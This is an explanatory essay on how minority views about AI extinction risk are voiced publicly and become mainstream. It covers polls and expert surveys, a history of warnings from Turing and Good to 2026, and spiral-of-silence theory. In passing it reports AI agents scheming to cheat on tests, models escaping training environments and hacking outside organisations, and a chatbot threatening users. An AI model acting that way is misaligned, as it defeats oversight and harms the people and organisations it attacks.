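# How minority views on AI risk are expressed publicly, and when they become mainstream

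## What is a minority view on AI risk, and among whom is it one?

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes serious harm through misuse, accidents or loss of human control. The harms range from faked videos and lost jobs to the death of everyone on Earth. Extinction risk from AI is the chance that advanced AI kills all or nearly all humans. Existential risk also includes futures where people survive but permanently lose control. Both terms usually come up in connection with superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. An AI lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

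The fear that AI will cause human extinction began outside the AI labs. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field of AI safety to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky argues that any superintelligence built with current methods will escape control and lead to human extinction. For years few people said such things in public, and those who did had a reputation as cranks. Whether theirs is still a minority view depends on which claim is meant and who is asked.

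### Four claims under one name

Arguments about AI risk run together at least four claims:

1. AI does serious harm now, for example through fraud, bias or disinformation.
2. People could lose control of future AI.
3. Extinction is a real possibility.
4. Governments or companies should pause or ban the development of superintelligence.

These claims are ordered from the mildest to the most demanding, but a person who holds one need not hold the others. Someone who fears for their job may want AI development halted without considering extinction. Others believe AI poses a danger of extinction and still build it. According to TechSpot, for example, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said his former colleagues understand the stakes but race anyway because they trust nobody else to act responsibly.

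In 2023, more leaders of AI companies publicly supported the extinction claim than the pause claim. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published an open letter asking labs to stop training their largest models for at least six months. The leading researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, but Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company to do so, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement asked for no restrictions, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it, as TIME reported.

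Lab employees made a similar distinction in July 2026, when more than 1,200 of them signed "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), it asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The text does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. People who do want a stop or pause have written separate documents, including *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a treaty.

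That proposal refers to a broad consensus that catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what people want) is a significant threat. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reports that experts disagree about the likelihood of a loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. Both statements can be true, because many people agree that a danger deserves attention but disagree about how likely it is. Anyone who quotes "the experts" on AI risk should say whether they mean expert opinion on whether the threat deserves attention or on how likely it is.

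Survey questions can also group different views on AI risk together. In the best-known one, AI researchers estimate the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent who expects everyone to die and one who expects people to survive under machine rule can give the same number.

### The stereotype of two camps

*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes and rejects a common caricature that sorts everyone who worries about AI into two camps, one concerned with present harms and the other with future risks. In this caricature, the present-harms camp cares about bias, inequality and mistreated workers, sees the problems as social and thinks the technology is oversold. The future-risks camp cares about extinction, sees the problem as technical and thinks the excitement is justified. People worried about present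 harms complain that talk of doom diverts money and attention, while people worried about extinction complain that critics insult them instead of addressing their arguments.

The essay concedes that the two sides have one large disagreement, over how likely AI is to get out of control. Much of their other disagreement follows from it, about how urgent the problem is, where money should go, and whether the other side is arguing in good faith. The essay also finds that they agree on a good deal, including their distrust of technology companies' commitment to ethics. Many people fit neither side, and people on both the political left and right fear uncontrollable AI.

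Researchers can test the complaint that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's current harms. A 2023 editorial in Nature argued that doomsday talk fuels competition between nations and lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which stories about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also finds the distraction argument largely unsupported. However, an experiment on individuals can't show whether such talk diverts research funding or regulators' attention, which is the stronger part of the complaint.

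Even if the stereotype is wrong, it gives people a reason to hold back some of their views. If someone says that extinction is possible, listeners may also assume that they are indifferent to biased hiring software and friendly to the labs. If someone complains about biased hiring software, listeners may assume that they are indifferent to extinction risk and hostile to the labs.

### A minority among whom?

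Worry about extinction from AI has been a majority view in polling of the American public. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov poll in which 53% of adults said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity.

Whether concern about existential risk is a minority view among AI researchers depends on what they are asked. When a 2023 survey asked for the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment, the median answer was 5%, so at least half of those who answered gave that figure or a higher one. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked more than 4,000 researchers in mid-2024 to name the one thing that most worried them. Only about 3% named existential risk, fewer than named hype. Adding every answer about alignment and control, advanced AI, disempowerment and unspecified safety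 fears brings the share to at most 12%.

O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the prominence of extinction in public debate. They are partly right, since most researchers in their sample did not name extinction as their top worry. But the question allowed only one answer, and even the most common, malicious use, drew only about 11%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) let 272 experts pick three areas of concern each, and still no risk reached 27%. A person can think extinction quite possible and worry more about disinformation because it is already here.

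Opinion may be divided differently on what to do about AI risk. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

Talk of extinction appears to be ordinary inside the labs. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described outsiders' shock at learning that leading researchers routinely debate and calculate the odds. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). This is one employee's account of what his colleagues think, which is weaker evidence than a poll of them would be. Coxon, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, said that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed the stakes and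 that senior staff worried more than junior staff. The labs may therefore be too broad a group to have one majority view.

Brookings observed in 2025 that policymakers tended to dismiss existential risk as overblown and speculative. Yet *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, found that a "sizable minority" of the people questioned, who work on security, feared a future outside human control.

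Doubt about AI risk is the minority view in some groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people attending a talk at Harvard, using a slightly reworded version of the 2023 researchers' question. Before the talk, their median answer was between 40% and 60%. People who choose to attend a talk on AI and extinction are hardly a random sample, but this kind of self-selection is how doubt can become a minority view within a group. Online forums devoted to AI risk also attract people by interest, and a newcomer there who thinks the danger is negligible could feel as outnumbered as a worried engineer in a sceptical office.

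The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who puts it at effectively zero. It also finds that the experts least familiar with AI safety research are the least concerned. Reading the research may well persuade people, but people who are already worried probably also read more of it, and the correlation cannot show how much each effect contributes.

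### What people believe, what they say and what they think others believe

It is easy to confuse what a person believes with what they say to friends, what they say in public, and what they think other people believe. An engineer might privately give extinction a 10% chance, admit to friends over dinner that her work frightens her, talk about "important safety challenges" on a conference panel, and assume that most of her colleagues are not worried at all. A survey that promises anonymity may record her private estimate, while a journalist would hear what she says in public.

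Coxon alleged a gap of this kind in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and voice fear in private. This is one man's testimony, and outsiders cannot easily check it. The signatures under "Pacing the Frontier" are firmer evidence. The GitHub user akrolsmir copied the public list on 28 July 2026 (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), when 267 of its 1,134 signers were anonymous, even though the letter's request was quite mild and Anthropic's chief executive had signed it by name. Some may have feared their employer, and others may have wanted to avoid strangers' attention.

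A second-order belief is a belief about what other people believe. A student who is lost in a lecture may see no raised hands and conclude that everyone else is following. That conclusion is a second-order belief, and it may be wrong. The theory of the spiral of silence depends on such beliefs. It holds that people who think they are outnumbered go quiet, which makes their side look even smaller. Researchers can measure second-order beliefs separately from people's own opinions. *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* did this informally. Before publishing the answers of 44 people who worked on long-term AI issues, it invited readers to enter their own probabilities and their guesses at the average and median answers.

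Preference falsification means stating in public a view that differs from one's private view because of social pressure. A dinner guest who dislikes the fish but joins in when everyone else praises it has falsified a preference. If he had kept quiet, he would only have concealed it. Social pressure could lead people to either understate or overstate their fear of AI. An employee might play down a fear of extinction to seem level-headed, and someone surrounded by alarmed friends might exaggerate one. Axios noted that many people took Hubinger's post for a marketing ploy, which amounts to accusing Hubinger of feigning fear.

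Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose each worker in an office hears privately that the firm is about to close. Nobody mentions it, because nobody can tell who else has heard. Once the manager announces the closure at a staff meeting, they can talk about it, even though they all knew already.

The Overton window is the range of positions a politician can hold in public without being treated as extreme. A member of parliament who proposed banning smoking in pubs would have looked like a crank in 1960 but would look unremarkable today. A view can lie outside the window even if many voters hold it in private.

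### Three meanings of "mainstream"

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) opens with the observation that the question of extinction "has moved from the margins to mainstream scientific and policy debate". A question can become mainstream while most people still answer no, so the word "mainstream" needs a definition. It can mean that more than half of some population agrees with a view in a poll, that elites such as scientists, executives, editors and officials can voice the view without losing standing, or that the view influences votes and law.

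A view can have any of these without the others. The claim that AI poses an extinction risk became respectable early, with the signatures of 2023, but governments were slower to act on it. Brookings noted that the 2025 Paris summit moved away from existential risk. By September 2026 the labs were asking for someone to slow the race, but the Trump administration largely resisted binding rules, arguing that China would not pause, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

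Polls and policy can diverge just as widely. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of US adults hold that view and that about eight in ten call it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, but President Trump opposed a slowdown. Few respondents thought either party was better at handling AI, so worried voters have no obvious way to vote on the issue. A large majority may also care only a little. Asking whether AI is moving too fast does not measure what political scientists call salience, the weight an issue carries in people's attention and votes. Agreeing that AI is dangerous also does not mean supporting a ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it.

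Lawmakers can also act on one of the milder claims while the extinction claim remains in dispute, because they can defend a safety law without saying whether AI might kill everyone. On 3 September 2026, the lead sponsors of three state laws on advanced AI issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), which the New York State Assembly published. It opens with recent cases of AI agents that schemed to cheat on tests and hacked real companies, and it warns of danger to digital infrastructure if researchers cannot stop models from "going rogue". A month earlier, in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), Josh Gottheimer, a member of the US House of Representatives, called for mandatory rules and pointed to models that had escaped their training environments and broken into outside organisations.

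## How did the public standing of AI risk change up to mid-2026?

The idea that machines might take control is about as old as the computer, but for half a century it had almost no public standing. It gained standing in two bursts, in 2014–15 and in 2023. Governments lost interest in 2024 and 2025, although most of the prominent people who had voiced the worry did not take it back.

### Good and the first warnings

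In 1951 Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, argued that computers would probably become more intelligent than their inventors and that people should then expect machines to take control. Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Nick Bostrom, notes that Turing did not say whether this would be good or bad. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, doubted that a machine could be completely intelligent and completely obedient at the same time. Herbert Simon, one of the first AI researchers, agreed that people would have to keep a computer's goals in line with their own, but was not convinced this would be difficult.

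The statistician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes alongside Turing, gave the idea its lasting form in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, and so on, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction. Novelists had explored the danger before him. Muehlhauser (2012) cites a 1947 story by Jack Williamson in which machines ordered to protect people interfere in every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists.

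Good was hopeful at first. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. But in 1998, when he was 82, he wrote in a biographical note for an award that "survival" should probably read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines. The filmmaker James Barrat reports in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, and that he discovered it only after Good's death, when a former assistant gave him a copy.

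Nothing in Barrat's account suggests that Good was afraid to voice his fears. He was a celebrity at Virginia Tech and earned more than the university's president. His ideas on AI seem to have done him no harm, probably because so few people cared about them.

### The online circle and the sceptical profession

By then, AI researchers had largely stopped trying to build a mind. After several funding slumps, known as AI winters, they worked on separate abilities such as vision and speech, and questions about what would happen if someone did build a mind came to seem distant or even silly.

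Outsiders took up those questions. In the 1990s, many of them met in an online discussion group run by the Extropy Institute, a Californian organisation whose members hoped technology would end disease and death. Bostrom joined in 1996 as a graduate student. He introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 and founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another member of the group, founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

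People in this circle also talked about uploading minds into computers and colonising the universe, and Bostrom has paid to have his body frozen after death. Anyone who found those ideas absurd had an easy reason to dismiss the warnings about AI. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that "cranks" had traditionally occupied the subject and that academics stayed away for fear of being mistaken for them. That left the subject to people with less scholarly reputation to lose, which must have reinforced the academics' impression of it. The Slate Star Codex blogger became interested in AI risk around 2007 and recalls in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* being told to come back when anyone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed in it.

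By 2009, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the main association of AI researchers, had convened a panel of leading figures to consider the long-term future of their field. He thought AI risk scenarios were worth asking about even if they were crazy or improbable. The panel met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the hazards of genetic engineering in 1975. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The group that studied these questions also suggested a campaign to tell outsiders how unlikely such outcomes were.

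The panel's scepticism was reasonable given what its members had seen. According to its report, AI scientists themselves called progress somewhat disappointing. The panel did not dismiss safety altogether, and it wanted more research on checking the behaviour of complex systems. The report conveys the general attitude, which Bart Selman, the panel's co-chair, remembered as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen." But it does not show how uneasy some members were. David McAllester, who led the long-term group, told Khatchadourian that he was uncomfortable claiming 99% certainty that people were safe for fifty years.

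### Bostrom, Hawking and Musk

Five years later, many researchers had changed their minds about how fast the field was moving. In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that in 2009 the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist. He said the mood had changed mainly because, after more than fifty years, machines were starting to see and hear. This was due to deep learning, which finds patterns in large amounts of data using networks loosely modelled on the brain. In October 2014, Tomaso Poggio of MIT predicted that it would take at least another twenty years of basic research before machines could describe the content of an image. A month later, Google announced a system that captioned photographs.

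The best-known warnings of 2014 still came mostly from outside the field. In May the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote an article for The Independent with Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook. *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, prompted by a Hollywood film then in cinemas, complained that hardly anyone outside a few small non-profits was doing serious research on the danger. The effort was indeed small; GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and Bostrom's institute at about $1 million each.

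Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published that summer, set out the old arguments with the rigour of analytic philosophy and became a best-seller. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In December Hawking gave the most famous version of the warning, that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports that he was answering a question about an upgrade to the system he used to speak.

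None of these men depended on AI researchers for a job, and even Russell, who worked in the field, was a senior professor. They did face ridicule. ITIF (2016), a Washington technology policy think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to the "alarmists" after a public vote, and its president named Musk and Hawking. It argued that needless panic could discourage investment in AI. *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI* (Polhemus, 2015) quotes the computer scientist calling predictions of computers turning on people "simply not realistic". Jaron Lanier, a researcher at Microsoft, told Khatchadourian that the whole dispute was really about religion.

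The best-known dismissal came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu. He told a conference in San Francisco that fearing killer robots now was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, as Higginbotham (2016) reported the same day in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, a written answer on Quora, Ng added that nobody had even landed on the planet yet. This argument is about timing, so it leaves open the possibility that superintelligence would be dangerous once it existed, and sceptics who rely on it have to reconsider whenever progress speeds up. Oren Etzioni, who ran a research institute in Seattle and called the fear a "Frankenstein complex", acknowledged to Khatchadourian that much of the disagreement came down to the time scale people had in mind. He said that nobody responsible expected anything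 remotely like true AI within five to ten years.

Etzioni also polled AI researchers and presented the results as a refutation of Bostrom. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* replied that he had not addressed the arguments that made Bostrom's book influential. The exchange shows how the grounds for dismissing AI risk had changed since 2007. The Slate Star Codex blogger noticed that after Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates voiced concern, critics stopped asking whether anyone respectable was worried and started asking whether any real expert was.

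By then, some AI experts were willing to discuss AI risk. In January 2015 Tegmark brought AI researchers and members of the safety community together in Puerto Rico. Someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights. Many prominent researchers signed an open letter from the meeting that called for work on making AI robust and beneficial. Musk pledged $10 million for such work, five times the combined yearly budgets of MIRI and Bostrom's institute, and academics applied for the money.

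Most researchers who now thought about the ethics of AI were concerned with privacy, jobs, weapons and driverless cars. Bostrom told Khatchadourian he feared that such topics would crowd out the longer-term concerns. When he addressed AI researchers at the Royal Society in London that year, he avoided talk of existential risk and assured them that he was not a Luddite. Scientists could now discuss the subject without being ridiculed, but mentioning extinction was still awkward. In the terms of the previous section, AI risk had become somewhat more respectable among elites, but the law had not changed.

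### Hinton and the peak of 2023

Over the next few years, some people worried about AI risk founded AI companies. Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 with the stated aim of making advanced AI safe and beneficial, and some of its staff left to found Anthropic in 2021. But the wider public had little reason to think about superintelligence until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

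A few months later Microsoft launched a Bing chatbot that threatened and berated some of its users. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a forum post from that period, describes sceptics who were changing their minds. They include the podcaster Russ Roberts and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who still doubted that chatbots were intelligent but had grown more worried about companies rushing them out. The writer found it easy to convince laypeople but hard to convince machine learning experts. One friend of the writer, who had worked at DeepMind, thought the danger was at least thirty years off and said that people who went on about it seemed like a cult. These are anecdotes, but the friend's objection repeats Ng's point that the danger is distant.

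On 1 May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's founders, confirmed that he had resigned from Google. He had worked for decades on neural networks, the basis of deep learning, and *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets* notes that he was also a vice president and engineering fellow at the company. When the New York Times implied that he had left to criticise Google, he denied it on Twitter, in a post that Dataconomy reproduced. He wrote that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had acted very responsibly.

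Hinton described how an employee weighs every public remark against its effect on the firm. This is milder than being silenced, which he did not accuse Google of doing, and probably more common. He gave up his post to speak freely, but he had far less to lose than a 30-year-old researcher with a mortgage. He was 75 and had worked at Google part-time for a decade, according to Daily Times' *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology’s dangers*.

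Hinton had only partly changed his mind, although the news coverage made it look like a conversion. His doubts about control were in print eight years before he resigned. At that same Royal Society event in 2015, Khatchadourian asked him whether people could control an AI, and Hinton answered that less intelligent things do not have a good track record of controlling more intelligent ones. When Bostrom asked why he did the research anyway, Hinton said that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". The main change was in when he expected the problem to arrive. In 2015 he expected no true AI before 2070, but in 2023, when far more people were listening, he thought that machines might soon be more intelligent than people.

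The one-sentence statement on extinction followed on 30 May 2023, signed by Hinton and the heads of the leading labs. After this it was much harder to claim that no real expert was worried. People who warned of extinction in 2007 had risked looking like cranks, but critics now questioned the signers' motives and suspected the companies of seeking publicity or rules that would shut out competitors. In October, SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) reported that Ng still thought the threat was greatly exaggerated. His opinion had barely changed since 2016, but he was now contradicting Altman, whom he had once taught machine learning at Stanford.

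Governments responded within months. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Two days later the UK opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration mentioned problems of control but not extinction. Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test advanced models. Policy had changed little before then, and most of what governments adopted was testing and reporting.

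### The retreat of 2024 and 2025

Official interest shifted quickly away from safety at the later summits. The Seoul summit in May 2024 covered innovation and inclusion as well as safety. The Paris meeting in February 2025 was called the AI Action Summit, and the New Delhi meeting in February 2026 was called the AI Impact Summit. In Paris, President Macron promoted €109 billion of investment in French AI, and the US vice president, J. D. Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Britain, which had started the series, and the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's closing declaration. That same month, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

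US policy also turned against regulation. California's governor vetoed a state safety bill in September 2024. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and his administration's AI plan, published that July, was titled *Winning the Race*. Supporters made two main arguments. Senator Ted Cruz said regulation would put the United States behind China, and Vance said it would protect the big technology companies from new competitors. ITIF had made a similar argument about lost investment when it gave Musk and Hawking their award, and nine years later US government policy was close to it.

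Vance had at least considered the other side. He had read *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems escape human control within a few years. When an interviewer then asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of hand, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, quotes this answer in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. Some of his friends took it as a sign that Vance was set on a suicidal race, while Soares was encouraged that Vance was engaging with the real problem. Both readings fit the answer, and on either one Vance could take the risk seriously and still think that slowing down alone would be worse.

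Progress in AI helps explain the rises of 2014–15 and 2023, but not the retreat, since models kept improving throughout 2024 and 2025. Changes of government, the money at stake and rivalry with China are more plausible causes, though it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The YouGov poll of October 2025 suggests that the change in policy did not reflect a collapse in public worry.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

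Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, in the middle of this retreat. The title sums up Yudkowsky's view of superintelligence. He had worked on the subject for about twenty-five years, much of that time in the circle that academics had avoided, and a major publisher was now selling his most extreme conclusion to general readers.

Soares described the search for endorsements a couple of months before publication. The pair wrote to famous strangers such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey and heard little back. They had much more success with people they had a slight personal connection to. Those who responded included the former US Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and the actor Stephen Fry. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and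 one said they had no time. Most people who worked in AI declined to comment.

Some elected officials praised the book in private, but none of the members of Congress among them would endorse it publicly. Soares also recalls a dinner at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest of them suggested that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that a greater worry was superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting in as little as three years.

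Soares concluded that the world was ready for blunt talk, but his evidence is too weak to show that. He was asking readers to preorder the book, he could not name the officials, and a retired central banker risks very little by endorsing an alarming book. He reported how many people he had asked and how each had answered only for the national security group. The refusals may be more informative than the endorsements, because the people who kept quiet in public were mostly those whose careers depended on AI or on votes.

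The book reached the New York Times best-seller list, and a former head of the Federal Reserve took its argument seriously in public. Reviewers were divided. The Guardian's reviewer found it clear but its conclusions hard to accept. Stephen Marche, in the New York Times, compared it to a Scientology manual, still treating its authors as members of a sect, much as Lanier had treated Bostrom's side ten years earlier.

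Before publication, Soares saw a real chance that politicians, journalists and the reader's neighbours would be taking the danger of extinction seriously by the end of the year. That does not seem to have happened. In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a research centre in Montreal, introduced an interview with him under the title *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). The introduction recalled the open letters and travelling "godfathers" of 2023, then observed that people had moved on and begun using AI for work, for school and to plan their children's birthday parties.

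That is an exaggerated impression, not a count of news stories. An open letter in October 2025 had called for a ban on superintelligence and drawn a great many signatures. But the remark about birthday parties suggests that the retreat had a cause besides politics, namely that people stop feeling threatened by a technology they use every day without disaster. They can still tell pollsters that AI might destroy humanity but have no reason to bring it up in conversation.

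The quiet lasted only until July 2026, when lab employees signed "Pacing the Frontier".

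## Why do people go quiet when they think they are outnumbered?

People may stop talking about a danger because it no longer interests them, or because they still worry about it but think everyone around them disagrees. The theory of the spiral of silence explains how the silence of those who still worry can make a common opinion look rare.

Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, who directed the Allensbach polling institute in West Germany, developed the theory after a puzzle in the 1965 federal election. According to AURA Lab's *spiral of silence*, the two main parties were level in voting intentions, but expectations about who would win swung sharply. She published the theory in 1974 and expanded it into a book ten years later.

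### From fear of isolation to silence

In *The Spiral of Silence* (1974), Noelle-Neumann assumed that most people care more about avoiding isolation than about their own judgment. She drew on experiments by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people judged the length of lines after hearing others give a plainly wrong answer. Many repeated it. She wrote that about a fifth never wavered, and that her theory was about the other four-fifths.

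To avoid isolation, people have to know which opinions are safe to express. Noelle-Neumann thought they judge this with a "quasi-statistical organ", an everyday sense of how many people hold each view, how strongly, and which view is gaining. A new employee who listens for a week before mentioning politics at lunch is relying on this sense.

People who think their view is winning talk about it freely, while those who think theirs is losing become less sure of themselves and say less. Everyone else then hears one opinion more often and more confidently than the other. Some of them go quiet in turn, and the process repeats. Noelle-Neumann took her historical example from Alexis de Tocqueville, who wrote that the French Church fell silent in the eighteenth century. In his account, believers feared being the only ones left, so they joined others in expressing a contempt for religion that they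 did not feel.

She expected the trend to matter more than the current balance of opinion. In January 1971, her institute asked West Germans about recognising East Germany as a second German state. About as many people supported recognition as opposed it, and roughly half of each side thought that most people agreed with them. But 70% of the supporters expected their side to grow over the next year, while 29% of the opponents expected the same of theirs. According to the theory, the supporters should have been more willing to speak, because someone who expects to be in the majority soon has little reason to fear isolation now.

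People depend on the media for facts about the world outside their own circle and for a sense of what others think. If journalists present one view more often, readers can mistake it for the majority view. According to the textbook A First Look, Noelle-Neumann believed that television speeds up the spiral of silence.

Some people speak up even when they think they are outnumbered. Noelle-Neumann called them the hard core, and suggested that after a long struggle a losing side may shrink to those who refuse to conform or keep quiet. They get used to isolation, and many seek out people and media that confirm their views. This is a fair description of the online circle where Bostrom and Yudkowsky discussed AI in the 1990s, except that their side had always been small.

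### How a majority can sound like a minority

Suppose 60% of a town's residents hold view A and 40% hold view B. A's supporters suspect they are outnumbered, so only 40% of them speak up, while 80% of B's supporters do. Out of every 100 residents, 24 speak for A and 32 for B, so anyone who judges by what they hear will conclude that B is ahead.

Now suppose this impression discourages A's supporters and encourages B's. Each round, the share of A's supporters who speak falls by ten percentage points, and the share of B's supporters who speak rises by ten points until they all speak.

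| Round | A's supporters who speak | B's supporters who speak | A's share of what people hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 80% | 43% |
| 2 | 30% | 90% | 33% |
| 3 | 20% | 100% | 23% |
| 4 | 10% | 100% | 13% |

In the fifth round nobody speaks for A, although 60% of residents still hold that view. If a tenth of A's supporters belong to a hard core who never go quiet, A's share of the people speaking stops falling at 13%.

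The ten-point steps are arbitrary, and real people don't all hear the same sample of opinion, but the example shows how much more willing to speak the smaller side has to be. A 60% majority sounds like a minority only if members of the other side are more than 1.5 times as likely to speak (60 divided by 40). If the difference is smaller, people will still hear more support for A than for B, and A's supporters can discover that they aren't outnumbered.

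### Strangers on a train

Noelle-Neumann measured willingness to speak by asking people to imagine a long train journey on which the passengers start discussing a controversial subject, and to say whether and how they would join in. The twelve subjects included abortion, the death penalty and unmarried couples living together. Her institute interviewed samples of 1,000 to 2,000 West Germans, mostly in 1971 and 1972. The interviewers also asked people what their own opinions were, what they thought most people believed and how they expected opinion to change.

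Across four political and social subjects, 36% of people would join the conversation and 51% would not. Willingness varied greatly with social position, with 47% of executives and senior civil servants willing to talk but only 19% of farmers.

The most striking comparison was among people who expected West Germany to become socialist. Of the 229 who welcomed socialism, 53% wanted to discuss it on the train, compared with 28% of the 388 who thought it a danger. Those who welcomed it were therefore a minority (37%) of the people who expected socialism, but a majority (53%) of those in that group who were willing to talk about it.

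Differences in political interest do not explain why people who welcomed socialism were more willing to talk than people who feared it. Noelle-Neumann separated people who were interested in politics from those who were not, and found a gap in both groups. Among the interested, 67% of those who welcomed socialism would talk, against 43% of those who feared it. Among people with little or no interest, the figures were 34% and 16%. Lack of interest does explain a lot of silence, since an interested person on the losing side was more likely to speak than an uninterested person on the winning side.

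The survey cannot rule out that people on the left were more talkative for some other reason. Noelle-Neumann argued that they spoke up more because their expectations about the future had more often been correct, which gave them confidence. A stronger test would compare people who hold the same opinion and differ only in what they think others believe.

On two of the twelve subjects, minorities of 17% to 25% were at least as willing to speak as the majorities. One minority opposed West Germany's treaties with Moscow and Warsaw, and the other supported the conservative politician Franz Josef Strauss. Noelle-Neumann considered both groups hard cores. She may have been right, but if a quiet minority confirms her theory and an outspoken one must be a hard core, no result can count against it. Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding who belongs to the hard core before they look at who speaks.

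### The size of the effect

Later researchers repeated the test in many countries and on many subjects. In 1997 Glynn, Hayes and Shanahan pooled 17 studies and found an effect that *Speaking up or Silencing out in the Face of Rising Right-Wing Populism* (Thurre, Gale and Staerklé, 2019) describes as small but statistically significant. *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski, 2018) pooled 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants. It found a correlation of 0.10 between how much support people thought their opinion had and whether they expressed it, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

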